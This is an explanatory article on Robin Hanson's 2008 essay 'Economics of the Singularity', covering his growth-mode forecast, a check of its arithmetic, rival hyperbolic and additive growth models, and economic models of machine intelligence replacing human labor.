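# Robin Hanson's "Economics of the Singularity": machine intelligence as a new mode of economic growth

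## What did Hanson argue, and how did he reach his forecast?

In *Economics of the Singularity*, a June 2008 essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the American economist Robin Hanson argued that the world economy may be heading for a jump in its growth rate as large as those that came with farming and industry. World product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, was then doubling about every 15 years. After the jump, it would double every week to a month. Hanson thought the most likely cause was machine intelligence that could do the work of human minds cheaply.

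Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He had trained as a physicist and worked in the aerospace industry before earning a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997. He was also a pioneer of markets in which people bet on future events. By 2008 he had been working on the forecast for ten years.

The essay appeared in a special issue on "the singularity" whose other contributors were mostly sceptical. Glenn Zorpette introduced the issue with *Waiting for the Rapture*, which mocks the hope of loading one's mind into a computer and living forever. The press release, which Nanowerk carried as *The singularity* (2008), lists pieces by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi on machine consciousness and by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann on the "baseless extrapolations" behind such visions. Hanson's essay was also an extrapolation, so it was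 open to the same criticism.

Outside Hanson's paper, "singularity" usually means the creation of intelligence greater than human. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose article closed the issue, launched the modern discussion of that idea with *Technological Singularity* (1993). He quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a still better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

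Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a rapid switch from one mode of economic growth to a much faster one. A growth mode is a long era in which output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. By this definition, singularities have already happened without machine minds, and the next one does not require machines smarter than people. In a blog post from the same month, *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson wrote that the next transition would change the growth rate "rather than capabilities directly". Unlike a mathematical singularity, his does not involve anything becoming infinite.

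### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. Suppose an economy produces 100 tonnes of grain and grows by 7% a year. It produces 107 tonnes the next year, about 200 after ten years, 400 after twenty and 800 after thirty. The yearly additions get larger, but the doubling time stays at about ten years. For a steady yearly rate g, the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by g, which gives 9.9 years when g is 0.07. A doubling time of 15 years means growth of a little under 5% a year, and one of 900 years means less than 0.1%.

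### The historical argument

Hanson began by asking why so few inventions noticeably affect the growth of the whole economy. A tractor has thousands of parts, and each part may rely on dozens of technologies. Even a large improvement in one part usually makes the tractor only slightly better, and further improvements to the same part help less and less. Personal computers doubled in power per dollar every couple of years, but people using word processors barely noticed.

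Hanson added that most small gains come from the people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. A system with many parts and many users therefore tends to improve smoothly, and the world economy has more of both than anything else people have made. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. On this account, steady growth means that these two effects roughly cancel.

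Growth in world product between 1950 and 2003 looked steady to Hanson. In figures compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison, he found no short burst of growth that he could attribute to a particular technology. A longer series, by the economist Bradford DeLong, covers some 7,000 years. For most of that time, output doubled about every 900 years. In the last few centuries, with the Industrial Revolution, the doubling time fell to about 15 years, making growth 60 times faster.

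For the time before farming, Hanson had to use population as a stand-in for economic output. This is reasonable as long as most people live near subsistence, because extra production then mainly feeds extra people. Our ancestors numbered about 10,000 two million years ago and about 4 million when farming began. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so each took roughly 230,000 years, which Hanson rounded to a quarter of a million. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The foraging figure is an average over nearly two million years, calculated from only two endpoints, so it doesn't establish that growth between them was steady. Hanson acknowledged this by making the figure conditional on a "fairly steady" pattern.

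He also suggested two earlier eras, the growth of animal brains and the growth of the universe, but called them very speculative. The essay gives few numbers for them, but Hanson had supplied some in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which the programmer Hal Finney reposted to a mailing list in October 2004, and in an earlier paper. The table compares the eras.

| Era | What doubles | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
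|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | Distance between galaxies | 10 billion years | About 1 | – |
| Brains | Size of the largest animal brain | 34 million years | 16 | About 300 |
| Foraging | Human population | 250,000 years | 9 | About 150 |
| Farming | Population, and output with it | 900 years | 7 | About 250 |
| Industry | World product | 15 years | 10 by 2008 | About 60 |

The three human eras make a plausible series, since each row measures roughly the same thing. The universe fits badly because it has barely doubled once, and because the step from galaxies to brains is above the range of 60 to 250 that Hanson gave in 2008 for all the switches. It is also hard to see why the spacing of galaxies should be evidence about the growth of an economy.

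Hanson's argument depends on how rarely the economy has switched from one growth rate to another. Fire, writing, computers and plastics each appeared within an era and did not change its growth rate. Only a handful of innovations, such as whatever lay behind farming and industry, changed the rate, and Hanson admitted that nobody knows precisely what they were. In another essay, he had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer, and that a single new technology was unlikely to push it quickly into very high growth. When Finney shared the 2004 piece, he wondered how that conclusion fit with the prediction that some computer technology would do exactly this. Hanson's 2008 answer was that the innovation would have to replace or greatly improve human labor, which receives most of the world's income.

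### The forecast

Hanson based his forecast on the record of similar past cases. He called this method an outside view, a term he took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. He complained that nearly everything written about a future singularity relied on an inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case at hand.

Hanson estimated that if the next switch resembles the last two, to farming and then to industry, growth will speed up by 60 to 250 times and world product will double every week to a month. Doubling every month would multiply it about 4,000-fold in a year. If the switch were as gradual as the one to industry, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold within two more years. A switch like the one to farming would be even more sudden.

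The 2004 piece gives a numerical example of the gradual case. The world economy grows 6% in 2040, and any increase in that rate in 2041 is no larger than an ordinary fluctuation. Growth then rises noticeably, to 8% in 2042, and reaches 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. People who waited for clear evidence before preparing would have very little time left, and Hanson worried most about those whose only income was their wages.

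Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting how many doublings each earlier era of growth had lasted. Foraging lasted nine and farming seven. Industry had already lasted ten, so by comparison with those eras a new transition was overdue. The era of brain growth lasted sixteen, which would put the next transition around 2075.

The weakest step in the forecast is the assumption that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Hanson wrote that the numbers might be similar "for some as yet unknown reason". In 2004 he had suggested a possible reason, that a new mode can start only when the old one has reached a certain scale. Farming had to wait until foragers were dense enough, and industry until there were enough farmers. But this doesn't explain why the required scale would be the same number of doublings away each time. Counting doublings of brain size has a further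 problem, because larger brains don't obviously mean more world product. Hanson acknowledged this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he began in 1998 and revised in 2000.

### Checking the arithmetic

The figures in Hanson's essay do not produce its forecast. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks, but Hanson wrote "from a week to a month". The figures do not produce his date either. Ten of the sixteen doublings were already complete, and the remaining six, at 15 years each from 2008, would end near 2098.

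The likely explanation is in the earlier paper, where Hanson fitted a curve to estimates of world product reaching back two million years. On that fit the switch to industry is still under way, and the doubling time will go on falling until it reaches 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives 38 days, and dividing it by 250 gives 9 days, which is close to a month and a week. The date falls into place too, because later doublings take less than 15 years. The paper has the next transition arriving in 2072 if industry lasts for as many doublings as the brain era did. (A different way of counting, which compares industry with foraging and farming, gave 2067 and 2075.)

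This is a reconstruction, since the 2008 essay doesn't mention a six-year doubling time, and Hanson described 15 years there as the steady doubling time that industry was approaching. He came closest to confirming the link in the 2004 piece, where he wrote that the economy was slowly nearing a "real industry doubling time of about six years". He forecast a new doubling time of 7 to 16 days, and allowed seventy years for the next seven doublings, or ten years each.

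Even on this reading, the essay seems to mix two sets of numbers. The speed-up of 60 comes from dividing 900 years by 15. If the industrial doubling time is actually 6.3 years, then industry sped up growth about 144-fold, and the forecast doubling time narrows to between 9 and 16 days. If it is 15 years, the forecast is three weeks to three months. The slow end of the forecast is a month only if the speed-up of 60, which assumes a 15-year doubling time, is applied to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

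The broad claim still holds, since an economy that doubles every three months grows sixteen-fold in a year. But the shorter doubling times assume that ordinary industrial growth is on its way to more than 11% a year before any new mode begins, an assumption that readers of the magazine could not have seen.

*Singularity, part 2*, a reply from the Foresight Institute, objected that growth would reach a true mathematical singularity if it kept speeding up by the same factor in every new era. Each era would be so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. The reply proposed a factor that shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step, from 250 to 60 to 15, which would bring the doubling time down from 15 years to one.

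Hanson's forecast does not depend on an endless series of switches between growth modes. He predicted only one more, and his paper allowed that expecting an infinite number might be quite unreasonable. The evidence that the speedup factor shrinks with each jump is also thin, because it rests on two jumps. If the earlier jump from brains to foraging is included, the factors are 150, 250 and 60, which do not decline steadily. Still, the objection makes the forecast less precise. With so few past cases, both a constant factor and a falling one fit the data, and using the falling one changes the predicted doubling time from weeks to a year.

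### How firmly Hanson held it

Hanson's forecast had changed before 2008. In a mailing-list message of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time "between one month and four years". In the paper as revised in 2000, the forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. A plain sum of four exponentials gave possible doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years, while the curve he preferred gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He also found his estimates of timing less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he gave a looser forecast that within a century or so the economy would change, in less than five years, to one that doubles every month or faster.

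The article's most confident sentence was stronger in the magazine than in the last draft Hanson sent. In print, he writes of our grandchildren's economy, "I expect it to follow a societal discontinuity more dramatic than" those of farming and industry. Hanson said on his blog that this was put "a bit too boldly". In his draft, the future economy "may follow" such a break, and the break was "just as dramatic" as the earlier ones. The magazine kept other cautious passages, including his warnings that a social and economic theory is less testable than one in physics and that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue, though he thought it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see".

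## Does economic history fall into separate growth modes?

Hanson made the statistical case for growth modes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper whose versions differ. In the May 2000 abstract, he wrote that the world may switch within a century to a mode with a doubling time "measured in weeks". In the December 2000 abstract, he put the doubling time in days but wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" such a mode. The May version contains the full set of fits.

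### The data

The series in the May version has 54 estimates of world product, from two million BC to 2000 AD. Nobody measured world product before the last century or two, so most of these are reconstructions. DeLong multiplied estimates of population by estimates of output per person. For early output per person, he relied on the Malthusian argument that richer populations grow faster near subsistence, so a population's growth rate indicates how rich it was. Hanson kept DeLong's values from 10,000 BC onward. He replaced the earlier ones, which he called "forty year old speculations," with two newer population estimates, of 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

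Both newer estimates are doubtful, as David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The figure of 10,000 comes from genetic evidence of a population bottleneck. It covers only the breeding population from which people today descend, so it leaves out other humans alive at the time. The half million comes from a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss and looks like an arithmetic error. Weiss assumed an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the article contained an error.

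The slip matters because the middle estimate is the main evidence that foraging growth was steady. With half a million people in 750,000 BC, population doubles about every 220,000 years before that date and every 250,000 years after it, which looks like a single exponential. With 9.65 million, population would have fallen by more than half before farming began. The estimates Hanson discarded, by the ecologist Edward Deevey, give doubling times of about 230,000 and then 160,000 years, so the average speed of foraging growth may still be roughly right. But three points are too few to tell whether growth was steady or came in bursts.

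The later estimates have problems too. DeLong took his link between income and population growth from the period between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, and applied it to the millennia before the escape. In the income estimates Maddison later published, income per person falls from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, while under DeLong's method it rises from $404 to $494. Population figures are also uncertain, by 100% for 10,000 BC and 75% for the year 1, according to one database that Roodman used.

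DeLong also added an extra quadrupling to growth between 1800 and 2000 to account for improvements in the quality and variety of goods that ordinary statistics miss. Roodman objected that goods improved before 1800 too. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, which includes this adjustment, so growth in his industrial era looks somewhat faster than it would in official figures.

### The curves

Hanson first modelled world product as a sum of exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. The fastest-growing term starts tiny and eventually overtakes the rest. He needed four terms because three fitted visibly worse. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious historical era. It seemed necessary only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a plain sum allows.

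He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode, x, with a new one, y:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is large, C is close to the larger of x and y, so growth changes abruptly once y overtakes x. When a is close to zero, the old mode continues to slow growth long after that. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights proportional to x^a and y^a. When y is ten times x, the new mode has 99.6% of the weight if a is 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the switch to farming, but only 55% if a is 0.094, his estimate for the switch to industry.

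Hanson argued that farming competed with foraging for land and labor and so replaced it, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

He compared both curves with a hyperbola, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy until output reaches infinity at a finite date. He also refitted the two exponential models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast growth over the next hundred years. The table gives his results from May 2000.

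| Curve | Average error | Doubling times | Growth forecast for 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three combined modes | 1.7% | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years | 22-fold |
| Sum of four exponentials | 1.8% | 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years | 35-fold |
| Hyperbola | 10% | Falls to zero in 2004 | – |
| Actual growth | – | – | 37-fold |

The hyperbola fits badly, but the comparison is uneven because it has three adjustable parameters and each of the other curves has eight. Hanson also found that most of the remaining error came from waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Estimates close together in time therefore tend to fall on the same side of the fitted curve, so the 54 estimates contain less information than 54 independent ones would.

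Hanson preferred the three combined modes, although the plain sum did better on the 1900 test. The combined curve did worse because, when fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted that industry would overtake farming in about 2060, rather than 2020 as in the full fit. In its favor, its estimate of the eventual industrial doubling time barely changed, from 6.4 years to 6.3.

Hanson's two curves fit the past almost equally well but gave very different forecasts, because only one has a regular pattern of speed-ups to extrapolate. In the combined fit, the successive speed-ups are about 150, 250 and 140, counting the step from animal brains to foraging, so the next doubling time falls within a narrow range. In the plain sum, they are about 150, 270, 15 and 4, and the next mode's arrival date could be anywhere from 1963 to 2162.

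### Two tests against the past

By 1900 industry was well under way, so the 1900 test shows only that the curves can extend an existing mode, which is easier than predicting a new one. A forecaster who knew only about foraging and farming could have used Hanson's method to predict industry, but would have had only one economic speed-up to work from, a factor of about 250. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by that factor gives an industrial doubling time of 3.7 years, which is not far from the fitted 6.3 but four times faster than the 15 years Hanson actually observed. The predicted date is much worse, since if farming had lasted for as many doublings as foraging, industry would have arrived more than a thousand years later than it did.

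In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson used evidence from prehistory to test his model against the view that human behavior changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago. He expected growth to accelerate smoothly from around 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed 5,000 years ago. As support, he quoted a report of stone-pointed spears in South Africa 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought possible, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites.

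These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they are weak evidence for growth modes, because a steady acceleration without modes would explain them just as well. The post also conflicts with the May 2000 fit. Hanson treats the switch to farming in the post as about as smooth as the switch to industry, but it is far sharper in the fit, where growth doesn't reach even twice its foraging rate until about 8000 BC.

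### Growth since 2000

The years since 2000 offer a further test of the combined fit, in which industry had not yet overtaken farming and growth was still speeding up. Finney doubted this and asked whether farming was really still the larger part of the economy. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) replied that growth midway through a transition is only half what it will be at the end, so a 15-year doubling time was consistent with the model.

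By May, Hanson accepted that much of today's non-farming economy would have to count as the "old" mode. He tentatively suggested the new mode might be science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double.

With his fitted values, Hanson's formula gives growth of about 5% a year in 2000, rising to nearly 6% by 2025. Actual growth has been slower. The International Monetary Fund's yearly figures, in DBnomics' *World* series, average 3.8% for 2001 to 2018, a rate that doubles output in between 18 and 19 years. World Bank figures in Statistics Times' *World GDP* show output rising from $11.07 trillion in 1960 to $92.83 trillion in 2023, at 2015 prices, or doubling about every 20 years. The IMF expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

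Part of the gap comes from DeLong's allowance for better goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding the same allowance to the IMF's figures shortens the doubling time to about 16 years. With that adjustment, output grew 2.2-fold between 2000 and 2018, compared with 2.6-fold under Hanson's formula. So growth has stayed close to the pace he described in 2000 and hasn't sped up.

This result fits the 2008 essay's simpler picture, in which industry is a steady mode with a doubling time of 15 years. It counts against the six-year doubling time that seems to lie behind the essay's forecast that the economy will double in weeks. It doesn't refute the six-year figure, because the fitted transition is so slow that the doubling time would still be about nine years in 2100. But nobody has yet observed an industrial world economy that doubles every six years, so a forecast that starts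 from that figure is based on another projection.

### Continuous acceleration

On the hyperbolic view, economic history has no separate growth modes. The growth rate is s·y^B, where y is the size of the economy or population and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is zero. If B is above zero, each doubling raises the growth rate, so the next takes less time, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates, and it reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

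In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a cause for the curve. More people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and as long as most people live near subsistence, more output feeds more people. Kremer collected population estimates going back a million years and compared the growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimate of B for the data up to 1960 was 1.22, which means that doubling the population more than doubled its growth rate.

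Roodman applied the same idea to world product and added random shocks at every moment, so an early plague or a lucky invention affects all later output. His model gives a range of likely values for each estimate in the series, given the one before, and most of the actual values fell near the middle of that range. Using data since 10,000 BC, he put B at 0.55, which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by almost half. The median date for infinite output was 2047, and other choices of data moved it to 2041 or 2060. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had estimated 2052, give or take ten years.

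Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse. He doesn't expect output to become infinite. He also points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only when economists assume that some input grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. If every input depends on output, growth tends to accelerate or die away.

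Recent history fits this view poorly. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, found accelerating growth in DeLong's data even without the allowance for better goods, but growth had fallen far behind the trend over the last half-century, probably because rising incomes stopped leading to more children. Births per woman worldwide fell from about five in the early 1950s to two and a half in the late 2010s, which broke the link from output to population in Kremer's loop. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer account of his work, Roodman answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. That may be true, but a history of slowdowns and bursts is closer to Hanson's picture than a smooth curve is. When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was mildly surprising, with a p-value of about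 0.1.

Hanson and the hyperbolic modellers mostly agree about the prospect of another speed-up. Hanson expected it to end within a few decades at most, when growth reached physical limits. Even if the next mode had a doubling time of two years and lasted for twenty doublings, he wrote, it would be over in forty years.

### Whether the data can decide

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the record is good enough to establish either pattern. Most population figures before the twentieth century are guesses, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. When Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population up to 1700, his range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he couldn't rule out zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. He added that the poor data also undermine his own result. If growth was not hyperbolic, he thinks the most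 likely alternative is messier than Hanson's modes, with irregular growth in each era under a rough ceiling that rose when the economy changed in basic ways.

Some acceleration before 1700 is hard to deny, however. World output grew very roughly fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before, and the 4 million people alive when farming began would have become some 50 billion by Roman times. Growth must therefore have been slower at some point in that period. But a single switch from foraging to farming explains this as well as a hyperbola does, so the calculation doesn't settle the dispute.

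If Garfinkel is right, we can't use either curve to predict the date or speed of the next change. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post about this debate, argues that another speed-up this century would still be plausible, because a few abrupt increases in past growth are reason to doubt that today's rate is permanent. The post concedes that separate modes would weaken the case somewhat, because there is no strong reason to expect them to follow a regular pattern.

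### Growth by equal steps

Hanson and the hyperbolic modellers both think of growth in percentages. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) questioned whether this suits total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. They compared an exponential model, in which productivity rises by a steady percentage each year, with an additive one, in which it rises by a steady amount. With American productivity in 1947 set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% forty years later, when productivity had doubled.

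Jones and colleagues started with a 90% weight on the exponential model and adjusted it according to how well each model forecast productivity ten years ahead. The weights hardly changed until the 1970s, but by 2022, when the data end, almost all the weight was on the additive model. The additive model also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries.

The size of the steps changes occasionally. In the American data they more than tripled around 1930, and *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) dates earlier changes to the late 1600s and early 1800s. On this account, history does have eras separated by rare breaks, as Hanson thought, but the percentage growth rate falls within each era and approaches zero unless there is a new break. Another break could come at any time, and neither model could have predicted the one around 1930. A new break would probably be small compared with Hanson's switches,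 which multiplied the growth rate by 60 or more. The 1930 break raised American productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to about 2%.

The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, objects that growth in steady steps clearly doesn't fit the data over long periods, which is why Philippon has to divide history into separate stretches. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can also trace out an accelerating curve. World product also depends on the number of workers and the amount of capital, so it can grow exponentially even when productivity doesn't. The tests use American data from 1890 and data for other countries from 1950, so they can't show how large a switch like the one to farming might be, though they do cover the period with the best measurements. American productivity growth has trended downward since the 1970s, while Hanson's six-year doubling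 time and the hyperbolic curve both require world growth to rise.

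## Why would machine intelligence speed up growth, and by how much?

Past growth rates don't show what would cause another jump, so Hanson needed a separate economic argument for machine intelligence. He started from labor because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. In IEEE Spectrum, he counted much of the rest as an indirect cost of labor, since company profits largely reflect earlier work by entrepreneurs. By contrast, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of a rich economy. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than 10% of American output.

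The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti made a similar point about software in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Software accounts for about 2% of American output. They calculated that if machines became infinitely productive at everything software now does, total output would rise by less than 2% on their preferred assumptions.

### Tasks as land and machines as a rising sea

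Hanson pictured the economy's tasks as a landscape in which the height of each point is the human advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. The sea covers the tasks that machines do better than people, and the two are equally good at the tasks along the shore. When machines get cheaper or smarter, the sea rises and covers more tasks.

A machine substitutes for human labor when it takes over a task that people did. It also complements human labor by making the tasks that still need people more valuable, because the economy needs both kinds of task done. Mass-produced cars, for example, raised the pay of machinists and designers in the 1920s and lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands. Hanson judged that complementing had so far outweighed substituting, and that this was why centuries of mechanization had mostly raised wages.

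The outcome could change if the shore reached a wide plateau, where the human advantage is nearly the same for many tasks. A small rise in the water would then flood all of them at once. Hanson expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were whole brain emulations, which are computer models of particular scanned brains, accurate enough to behave as those brains would. Emulations should therefore be about as good as people at most tasks.

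Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories can make machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise human ones, which he thought could double or quadruple growth by itself. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of a worker would fall with it. Finally, a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster.

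### The growth model

Hanson had already put numbers on the first two causes in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper that later authors date to 2001. His simplest model uses a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is the level of general technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input, so if β is 0.5, 1% more capital gives about 0.5% more output.

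The growth rate of output, g, is therefore the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of each input multiplied by its exponent. When growth is steady, capital grows at the same rate as output. Computers grow faster, at g + c, where c is the rate at which their prices fall, because the same spending buys more of them each year. Human labor grows only as fast as the population, at a rate h. With a for growth in general technology, this gives

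g = a + αh + βg + γ(g + c)

and solving for g gives

g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

Machines that can replace workers multiply as fast as other computers, so when they take over labor, its exponent moves from α to γ. Hanson set a at 1%, h at 1.5% and β at 0.5. He also assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c 34.7%.

| Case | α | γ | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
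| Ordinary computers only | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines take over all labor | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |

(These are continuous rates, so 45% compounds to 57% over a full year.)

Nearly all of the speed-up comes from falling computer prices. If c were zero, growth after the machines took over would be 0.01 divided by 0.23, or 4.3%, no faster than in the first row. Making workers quickly adds little by itself in this example, contrary to what Hanson suggested in 2008. If computer prices halved every four years instead of every two, growth would be about 25%.

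The model supports a much smaller jump than the historical extrapolation. Growth rises tenfold, compared with 60 to 250 times in the earlier switches, and output doubles in a year and a half rather than in weeks. The two methods gave closer results when Hanson wrote the paper. He cited his 1998 projection from economic history, whose median forecast was that output would double every one to two years, starting around 2025. He later revised the extrapolation to weeks but offered no economic model that produces doubling that fast. 2025 has also passed with world growth at about 3%.

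Hanson called his assumptions conservative, and the result is very sensitive to them. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. When he raised all the exponents by 20%, the new doubling time fell below six months. If they added up to 1, as many growth models assume, the denominator in the growth-rate formula would be zero once machines took over, and no steady growth rate would exist.

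To include his third cause, he also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated without limit. This looks too explosive, because capital's share of income in American business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, in the figures Jones and Tonetti use, without any such acceleration. The comparison is loose, since the extra income went to capital of all kinds, but an economy that close to runaway growth should have shown some acceleration.

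### Why wages can fall while owners grow rich

Before machines can replace workers, wages in Hanson's model are a fixed share of output per person, so they rise as the economy grows. Once machines can do the same work, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs to do it. Wages then fall with the price of computers, halving every two years, while output doubles every 18 months. After ten years, the wage would be about a thirtieth of its starting level and output about ninety times as large.

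The wealth of people who own a fixed share of the capital would grow as fast as the economy. In 2008, Hanson gave as examples the owners of real estate and of businesses that build, maintain or supply machines. The machines would be poor, because their number would grow faster than output. Competition among them would push their pay down to what a machine needs to keep running, far below what a person needs to live.

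Human wages could still rise if people were willing to pay for human service, perhaps for its status. In the third row of the table, human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, and wages grow with output per person. But that exponent is a fifth of the original, so wages would first fall by four-fifths relative to output. At 31% growth, they would take between five and six years to recover from a sudden fall of that size.

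Hanson then replaced the single switch with a range of jobs that machines take over one by one. In this version, wages rise for a long time because each job that machines take raises the value of the rest. Wages fall only when machines do most jobs and the human advantage in the remaining ones stops increasing. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, describes a similar path in which wages probably rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse.

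*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030 for the AI company Anthropic. In the model, workers who lose their jobs must look for work in other occupations. The growth rates below come from the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), and the other figures from a Chinese news report, Ge's *程序员转行电工？* (2026).

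| Scenario | Yearly growth | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 1.6% higher | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 8.3% higher | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 32.4% higher | 45.2% |

Labor's share of income is now about 60%. In the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, total pay hardly changes, and unemployment reaches 12%. Korinek and colleagues left out robots, so displaced programmers can still become electricians or nurses. In Hanson's terms, the sea has flooded only the office jobs. Wages in his model fall so far because machines eventually take the physical jobs too.

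### Tasks that hold back the rest

In Hanson's production function, output grows without limit if machines keep getting better at some tasks, even if the other tasks never improve. This is because the function has an elasticity of substitution of 1. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If it were below 1, each task could hold back the whole economy, however well machines did the others.

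Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this lower range in 2019. They found that such bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth, but that growth could still explode if AI took over all production of goods and ideas. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of desktop computers, which now have 100 million times as many transistors as the ones people used in the 1970s. People are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

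Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3. At that value, if 5% of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output less than fourfold. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the case of Hanson's model where people also keep 5% of tasks, the economy goes on growing by 31% a year. This difference, the biggest between his model and the later ones, comes from the choice of elasticity.

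Their study of the past supports another part of Hanson's argument. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kinds of tasks. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, as in Hanson's second cause. These results depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated and when. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the machines' lead shrinks to 0.1 points a year.

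In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving at the historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

### Models with explosive growth

Economists have recently used "explosive growth" to mean growth in world product of about 30% or more a year. Tom Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could cause it by letting capital do the work of labor. More output would then pay for more machine workers, which would produce more ideas and more output. This would restore Kremer's loop, with machines in place of people. Philip Trammell and Korinek described similar possibilities in a 2020 survey of growth models.

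Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added in 2023 that growth could explode even without increasing returns, where doubling all inputs more than doubles output, because the number of AI workers might grow fast enough. Their mechanism is close to Hanson's first two causes combined.

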